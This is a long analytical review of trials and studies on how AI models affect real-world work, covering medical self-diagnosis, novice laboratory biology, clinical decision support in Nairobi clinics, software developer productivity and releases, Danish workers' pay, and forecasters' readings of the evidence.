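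The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group with no model. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

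| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | a little under half |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from model users |

The control group's figure in the first row is calculated from its odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the participants with a model. So participants would have done better at this task with a search engine.

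The first row probably makes the models look somewhat better than they were, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. A model that named many conditions had more chances than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. The second row, which covers advice on what to do, matters more to a patient. Even with the full scenario, the models were right only a little more than half of the time, far below their exam results.

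Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted the outcome. They gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were almost unrelated to how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

### Where the information was lost

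The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. This drop accounts for about 26 of the 60 points between the models' own result and the participants'. The other 34 points were lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to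 seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, while 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were relevant. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

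Doctors don't rely on patients to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions come with this account already written, so they skip the part of the job that contributes most to the diagnosis. Doctors are trained to get the context that the 2024 models lacked. On this reading, the failure belongs at least partly to the models, which is good support for the skeptics' claim that exam skill does not carry over to real work.

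*MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines the same weakness in somewhat newer models, sorting 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash by type of error. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough information but hedged or recommended general tests instead of committing to a diagnosis. Stronger models failed less often, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for all three.

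Tests without human participants may still miss problems that arise when people use a model. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model acting as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did. The human participants were not ill, though. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone paid £2.25 to read about it, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

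### Novices in a laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills, because models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. Most of the team works at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one author works at METR.

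The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers.

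Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to say much about the difference. If the rate without AI is taken as 6.6%, the confidence interval allows a rate with AI of about 2% to 17%.

The results on single tasks and on partial progress are more favorable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people completed the tasks, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results from all five, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval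 from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would manage a task with the internet alone, about 28% would manage it with AI, but the true figure could be as low as 15% or as high as 52%. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the method after they knew how few people had finished.

The trial therefore found no benefit comparable to the models' lead over experts on benchmarks, though it can't rule out a useful gain. Benchmarks test written answers, but laboratory work also requires manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models also made errors. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that depended on details specific to the experiment. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked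 for the right ones about as often.

The experienced programmers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The novices with AI, by contrast, became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A failed experiment is obvious, whereas programmers rarely get such clear feedback on their speed.

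### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

The best results come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check what a clinician types into the patient's record and returns a colored signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's heart and says the tool led her to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

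*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. Penda had assigned clinicians to the two groups in a way equivalent to a random draw. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work at Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis.

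These gains were in ordinary care with real patients, which neither of the other trials studied, but the physicians judged only the written record. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would appear to have made an error. The tool led clinicians to write longer notes, which may be one reason the largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only about 4% of the patients reached said they were not feeling better. Most of these errors probably did little harm, or none that a patient would notice within eight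 days, so even a large reduction in errors could leave patients' answers almost unchanged.

The extra care lengthened the median visit by 26%, from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it. Measured by time taken, as in METR's study of programmers, AI slowed these clinicians more than it had slowed the programmers. But Penda was trying to prevent errors rather than save time, so the longer visits may be worthwhile.

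### The randomized trial that followed

A stricter test began in the same network four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again ran on GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers from Kenya's KEMRI–Wellcome programme and several British universities led the trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

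The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution, but there is a good explanation, as the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without; at another, the numbers were 310 and 723. The adjusted figure allows for such differences, and results favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible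 range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a benefit of this size. They estimate that detecting modest effects on hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians with AI again did better when six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. These records are also an imperfect guide to care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. Antibiotic spending provides some evidence of a change beyond the notes. It fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents, but the researchers made this comparison only after the trial. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary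 care trial* (2026), from a British research centre involved in the trial, puts the better decisions in its headline, although the outcome the trial was designed to measure didn't clearly change.

### Expertise, workflow or the age of the models

The trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison of their results, but the differences give some idea of what matters.

| Study | Who used the AI | Models | How the exchange started | Result with AI |
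|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (2024) | The user described the problem | Fewer relevant conditions named, no better choice of action |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | The user asked for help | No higher completion rate, some signs of faster progress |
| Korom and colleagues | Trained clinicians | GPT-4o (early 2025) | Automatically, from the patient's record | Fewer errors in the record |
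| Agweyu and colleagues | Trained clinicians | GPT-4o (mid-2025) | Automatically, from the patient's record | Better records, no clear change in treatment failure |

The user's expertise is not enough by itself to explain why only the trained clinicians clearly benefited. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed cases only marginally better with a language model. In both, the AI did better on its own. Expertise may matter less for judging a model's answer than for giving the model the information it needs. Penda's clinicians had already examined the patient and recorded the symptoms before GPT-4o received the case, so the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial, incomplete information from the user, hardly arose.

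Penda's changes to its tool are better evidence that workflow matters, because the tool used an AI model throughout. In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The next version ran automatically. Penda first considered having it check a case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda settled on a check each time the clinician finished a section of the record.

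During the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors fell by only 4%. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group that couldn't see the warnings. Treatment errors then fell by 13%. By a rough calculation, the change in the error figures is a little under twice its standard error, so chance could account for some of it. The drop in unresolved warnings is clearer evidence of improvement.

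This may also help explain the weaker result of the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red warnings that the physicians reviewed, and partly followed another 57.3%. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier study. Korom and colleagues had found that people with the tool gradually made fewer of the mistakes it warns about. Habits learned this way would make the two groups more alike.

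None of the four studies used a model released in 2026. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in a journal 16 months later, after several newer generations of models had appeared. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) is more recent, but like many tests of newer models, it had no human participants, so it can't show how well people would do with those models.

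Newer models would probably help some of these users more than others. The laboratory novices had the most to gain, because the models gave them wrong details that a better model might get right. A model with more medical knowledge would help the public little, since the models of 2024 already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but one that asked better questions and made its best suggestion clearer could help them a great deal. In Nairobi, the physicians judged 92% of the red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. A better model could improve the other 8%, but the physicians also judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the warnings to be unjustified in 72% of cases.

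## From faster coding to finished software and company results

Most of the trials described so far timed or graded single tasks, such as a bug fix, a diagnosis or a cell culture. A company that pays for AI tools wants finished products and revenue, and turning a completed task into either usually requires more work from other people. Researchers have traced this process furthest in software, where code-hosting sites and app stores record most of the steps.

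### Why faster coding need not mean faster delivery

Suppose that a feature takes 100 hours to deliver, of which 30 go on writing code and the rest on working out what customers need, reviewing, testing and meetings. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the 30 hours become 15 and the total falls by 15%. In general, if coding takes a share f of the time and AI makes it k times as fast, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

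(1 − f) + f/k

Even if coding took no time at all, the total would fall by only 30%.

The 30% figure is realistic. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code make up about 25% to 35% of software development. The post puts the overall improvement from doubling the speed of this step at 15% to 25%, which is slightly too high. By the formula, it would save 12.5% to 17.5% of development time, so a team could deliver 14% to 21% more in the same period.

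The calculation assumes the other steps stay the same. AI may shorten some of them, for instance by drafting documentation, but it can also lengthen review. If review takes 20 of the 100 hours and grows by half because there is more unfamiliar code to read, the saving falls from 15 hours to five.

It also treats delivery as one person's work. When different people handle different steps, the slowest step sets the pace. If a team writes twenty pull requests a week but can review only ten, it still finishes only ten, and its review queue grows by ten every week. To finish more, it can add reviewers, review each change faster, or let changes through with less review.

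### A company that ordered doubled productivity

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the anonymous company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

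The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer created 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged PRs and includes engineers' inactive months, rose 2.31-fold.

AI did not necessarily cause all of this. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had increased a developer's PRs by 46% by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. In a less strict version of the comparison, it doubled after nine months.

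The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two other methods compare each new user only with people who had not yet started. They estimate average gains since adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, because they treat the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI. That is plausible, but the rise overlapped with AI adoption, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

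They also describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, had a public target, paid for unlimited use and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers working on large, mature projects were slower with AI.

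Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, about twelve times as fast as pull requests per developer. That still comes to about $20 per pull request, far less than an engineer's time would cost.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's PR volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many PRs. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved about half of all PRs without writing anything, and the share on which they left a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

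By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of PRs with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers, so reviewers were not doing less. But the number without a human comment quadrupled, and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

Pull requests (PRs) that the company labeled as written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the number of PRs rose sharply, one in ten PRs with human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Average waiting times recovered mostly because fewer PRs went through human review.

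Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of PRs that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written PR with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of PRs that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. These measures are weak evidence of quality, since a faulty change gets reversed only if someone notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues also note that their measures miss outages and the cost of maintaining the code later.

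The study did not measure how good the company's automated reviewers are, so it is unclear whether the company removed a bottleneck or only stopped checking. Maintainers recruited by METR rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed automated tests. If this company's engineers would have rejected a similar share, some of its doubled output is code it would not have merged a year earlier.

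### Microsoft's rollout

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used them. It modeled how the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. From January to the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

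The gain seems to have lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study by He and other colleagues found that the benefit of Cursor in open-source projects faded within about three months. To check their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues also ran it with a false start date in October 2025 and correctly found no effect.

The adopters volunteered in the first week, so they may be unusually keen or skilled, and the 24% gain may not apply to engineers who start later. But Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI tools. The gain over working without any AI could be larger.

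The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more PRs in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These figures probably overstate the agents' effect, because an engineer who takes two days off uses the tools less and merges less. The researchers treat the pattern as an association.

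In the same kind of comparison, the gain was about 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and about 11% in weeks with Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues find this surprising because developers' public comparisons at the time generally favored Claude Code. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different work, or that Microsoft had fitted its own tool better to the way its staff work. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

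### What a pull request measures

Both companies' results depend on counting PRs, and a PR can be a corrected spelling mistake or a month's work. PR counts are most likely to mislead when managers set a target, because developers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. checked for such splitting and found that the median PR instead grew from 35 to 61 lines, while the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers created 2.1 times as many PRs for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, so routine chores do not account for the increase. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it.

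This makes outright gaming unlikely, but it doesn't show how valuable the extra PRs were. Larger PRs don't necessarily accomplish more, since AI-written code is often wordier. More bug fixes could mean that developers are clearing old faults or repairing new ones, and the researchers could not tell which without the company's issue tracker. One Microsoft engineer reported using Copilot CLI to split a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer would never have attempted before. Like the "Cadillac tasks" that METR described, this change counts fully as output even if it had little value to anyone else.

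PR counts are still useful for comparing the same people over time if reviewers' standards stay the same. Both studies give good evidence that AI helped developers get more code merged. To find out whether customers received more software, researchers have to measure what happens after code is merged.

### From commits to releases and users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from their first use of an AI tool. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, who was less likely to have such tools. The table gives the estimated change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete in 2022 and for agents working under developers' supervision in 2025. A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install.

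| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's headline figures, which combine these effects and include agents that work on their own, are 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The comparison is not quite fair. Agents working alone can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues estimated no release effect for them. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

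The commit figures also give every developer equal weight. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who made 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who made 20.7. Weighting each group by its earlier output reduces the overall increase from 109% to about 70%. Some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI, since people tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits.

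Counting releases may understate progress, because a project that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule even when each version contains more improvements. The release estimates are also based on the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among the tools that Demirer and colleagues report separately, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases (29%), while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

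App stores provide a check that does not depend on developers' habits. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. But in all three stores, total use of new apps in their first three months was no higher than for earlier cohorts. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

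Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps brought users little benefit, through either more use or better choice. The conclusion about choice seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still have risen by a third. More people may have found an app that suited them, even if they spent no more time on apps overall.

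The data can't distinguish between at least two explanations for the flat total use. The new apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention and few ways to discover new apps. If attention is the limit, even an excellent coding model would not raise total use much. App store data also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

### How much of the loss is due to the models

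Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each step combines the output of the step before with human effort. If one step's output is multiplied by G and people put in the same effort as before, the next step's output is multiplied by

[θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a step's output depends on the step before it, and σ is how easily more of that earlier output can replace human effort. A σ near zero means earlier output and human effort are needed in nearly fixed proportions. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula predicts 55% more files, and the measured increase was 51%.

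With these values, extra code soon adds little. As G grows without limit, G^−3 approaches zero and the next step's output rises by at most 59%. When the formula is applied to all five steps after writing code, a tool that wrote unlimited code but did nothing else would increase releases by only about 9% in this model.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped with later steps. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the figures for files, commits and PRs. Their model, which they call highly stylized, assumes that developers do not shift their effort to wherever the work piles up, but it suggests that the limit moves as the tools improve. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's view that people still do some of the later steps only because AI is not good at them.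 A slow release can therefore reflect a weakness of the models as well as a slow organization.

The two research teams disagree about why the gains grew over time. He et al. found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but could not separate this effect from that of better models. When they tested a made-up model release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These users' gains leveled off in the summer of 2025 and rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise.

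Practice alone would not normally cause a sudden jump in commits in the month a new model came out, so better models probably explain much of it. The developers' months of experience may also have helped them use the new model well. If better models were the main cause, they raised real output within weeks, at least as measured by commits. Nobody has yet traced the jump through to software releases or revenue.

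### Danish workers' pay and hours

Outside software, few researchers can follow work step by step, so they look at pay and hours instead. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful. They linked the answers to employers' records. Most employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots, and many employers had their own chatbots.

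Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, or roughly an hour in a full-time week. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and their confidence intervals rule out changes larger than 1%. A revised version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* follows the workers until two years after ChatGPT's launch and rules out changes larger than 2%. It finds no effect even among intensive users or at workplaces that had invested heavily. Adoption was associated with changes in workers' tasks and with moves to other occupations.

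We can learn little from these results about whether the chatbots worked. An employee who saves an hour may use it for something else, leaving recorded hours unchanged. Employers may keep most of the gain, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that little of it reached wages. If a third of a 3% saving went into pay, earnings would rise by 1%, about the smallest change the study's first version could detect. The data come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks. The study is good evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change pay or employment, but its measures could miss a gain in output, and the study doesn't show how the agents of 2026 have affected the companies that bought them.

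## How skeptics and forecasters read the gap

METR published its slowdown trial in July 2025. Over the next sixteen months, people drew opposite conclusions from it and from later studies. Some thought the results showed a permanent weakness of AI, while others thought they described tools that were soon out of date. A group of forecasters tried to use the results to predict dates.

### METR's own reading

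To keep readers from concluding too much, METR wrote in its post about presenting the trial that it suspected the slowdown might not hold for other workflows or future models. METR was similarly cautious about the models' limits in its March 2026 study of maintainers' decisions. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists better understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities as one of the organization's aims.

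METR itself kept using its finding that developers misjudged their own speed. In May 2026, it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that cited a survey of how staff used the company's models (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

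In a LessWrong discussion that the user wunan started, one commenter went further and cited the trial as a reason not to believe Anthropic's figures, in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times. The trial doesn't justify rejecting the figure entirely. If those users overstated their speed-up by about 50%, as the developers in the trial did, a reported doubling would be a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which is still a gain.

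### Naam and the fifteen-minute task

The new results supported some earlier skeptics more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected usefulness to lag behind capability, and the weak effects on releases and pay fit that view. But Kapoor's 2026 survey of agent projects found that benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. A trial that times programmers can't test Gary Marcus's claim that the models don't reason, because a tool can slow people down for many other reasons.

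In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam based his argument on figures that OpenAI had published about its own research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimated that their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year.

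He compared this with an estimate based on benchmarks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that METR's time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its index of benchmark scores. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could do reliably. He concluded that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

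Naam repeated the comparison in November with newer data. He put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Benchmarks implied horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. OpenAI's figure had risen between June and October, but far more slowly than the forecasts he was criticizing had predicted.

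The size of these gaps depends on whose time defines the length of a task. METR's times come from generally skilled people, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam mentions this and points out that the gaps are larger than tenfold. But a full tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold and a 41-fold gap to about fourfold.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing assumes that OpenAI's researchers kept giving the models similar work. If they handed over vaguer or harder tasks as the models improved, the success rate for tasks of a given length could stay flat while the models got better. Microsoft's engineers may have done the same with Copilot, whose merge rate hardly changed over several months. He concedes that his comparison is not like for like and that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

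OpenAI's figures also measure how often a model finishes a task without help. That matters for Naam's main subject, whether AI could soon improve itself with no people involved, but it is a much weaker guide to how much time a researcher saves by working with the model and correcting it.

### Karpathy's change of mind

The best-known change of position came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. In October 2025, he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the models are not there" and that companies were exaggerating what their agents could do. According to Fortune (2025), he called the results "slop" and said artificial general intelligence was at least a decade away.

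By late December, he sounded very different. "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," he wrote on X (Business Today, 2025). He thought AI could make developers ten times more powerful if they learned to manage agents, prompts, memory and permissions. In January 2026, he described a "phase shift in software engineering" that had begun around December. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but agents wrote about 80% of it in December.

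The reversal is smaller than it looks, because Karpathy was using two standards. Willison (2025) noticed that in the October interview, Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one could hire. An agent can fall well short of that and still write most of a programmer's code under supervision. In January, Karpathy still compared the models to "sloppy junior developers" and complained that they made subtle conceptual mistakes, acted on wrong assumptions and did not ask clarifying questions. Not asking would make it harder for them to recover what short requests leave out.

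His account also gives only the share of his code that agents wrote, not how long his work took. The developers in METR's first trial were sure they had saved time when they had lost it. Records of what people did are better evidence for a change around December. Willison (2026) points to the GitHub record of Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who made 1,658 contributions in a year, with a marked increase from December to February. Demirer and colleagues found a similar jump among the early Claude Code users they followed. But both records measure activity, not whether these people finished more valuable work.

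The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* uses Karpathy's change and METR's results to argue that newer tools have made the trial's result outdated. It accepts that the slowdown was probably correct for early 2025. One participant, Domenic Denicola, had described models that got stuck in loops on simple problems and had "strong but outdated or wrong priors", faults that a better model might not have. The post then treats developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that the tools had become much better.

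That last step assumes people refuse because AI makes them faster, but most developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor after AI had slowed the group down, perhaps because the work felt easier. The refusals show that developers value AI, but measuring how much time it saves still requires a trial with a control group.

Others argue that better prompting and feedback would close the gap. This is a fair objection to METR's grading studies, because a single attempt can't show what the same model would produce after two rounds of review. But feedback takes someone's time. In Microsoft's .NET project, maintainers accepted far more of the agent's work after review than at the first attempt, but often only after people had edited the code. If feedback makes the work acceptable, it closes the gap in quality, but that doesn't show how much time the developer saves.

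### Turning scores into dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had to quantify these arguments. Its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. One of the group's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

In the group's original model, a forecaster chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would reach it. Forecasters had to account for any gap between benchmarks and real work when choosing that horizon, so a forecaster who thought benchmark tasks were easier than real ones would choose a longer one.

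Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They attributed the change to METR's revised measurements, three newly tested models, a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons, and a lower requirement for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo now required an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

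METR had published its study of maintainers' decisions the month before, but neither that study nor the slowdown trial is among the four reasons. The grading gap could have mattered a good deal, because at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months, a sevenfold difference in horizon amounts to about 11 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brought his date forward by about six months. So he reduced his allowance for the difficulty of real work shortly after METR had found new evidence of it, though he may already have thought three years was too cautious.

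By August, the group had come to see the unknown requirement as a serious weakness of this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to start from the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies. If U is today's speed-up, d is the number of months in which U − 1 doubles, and A is the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide, the wait in months is

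d × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

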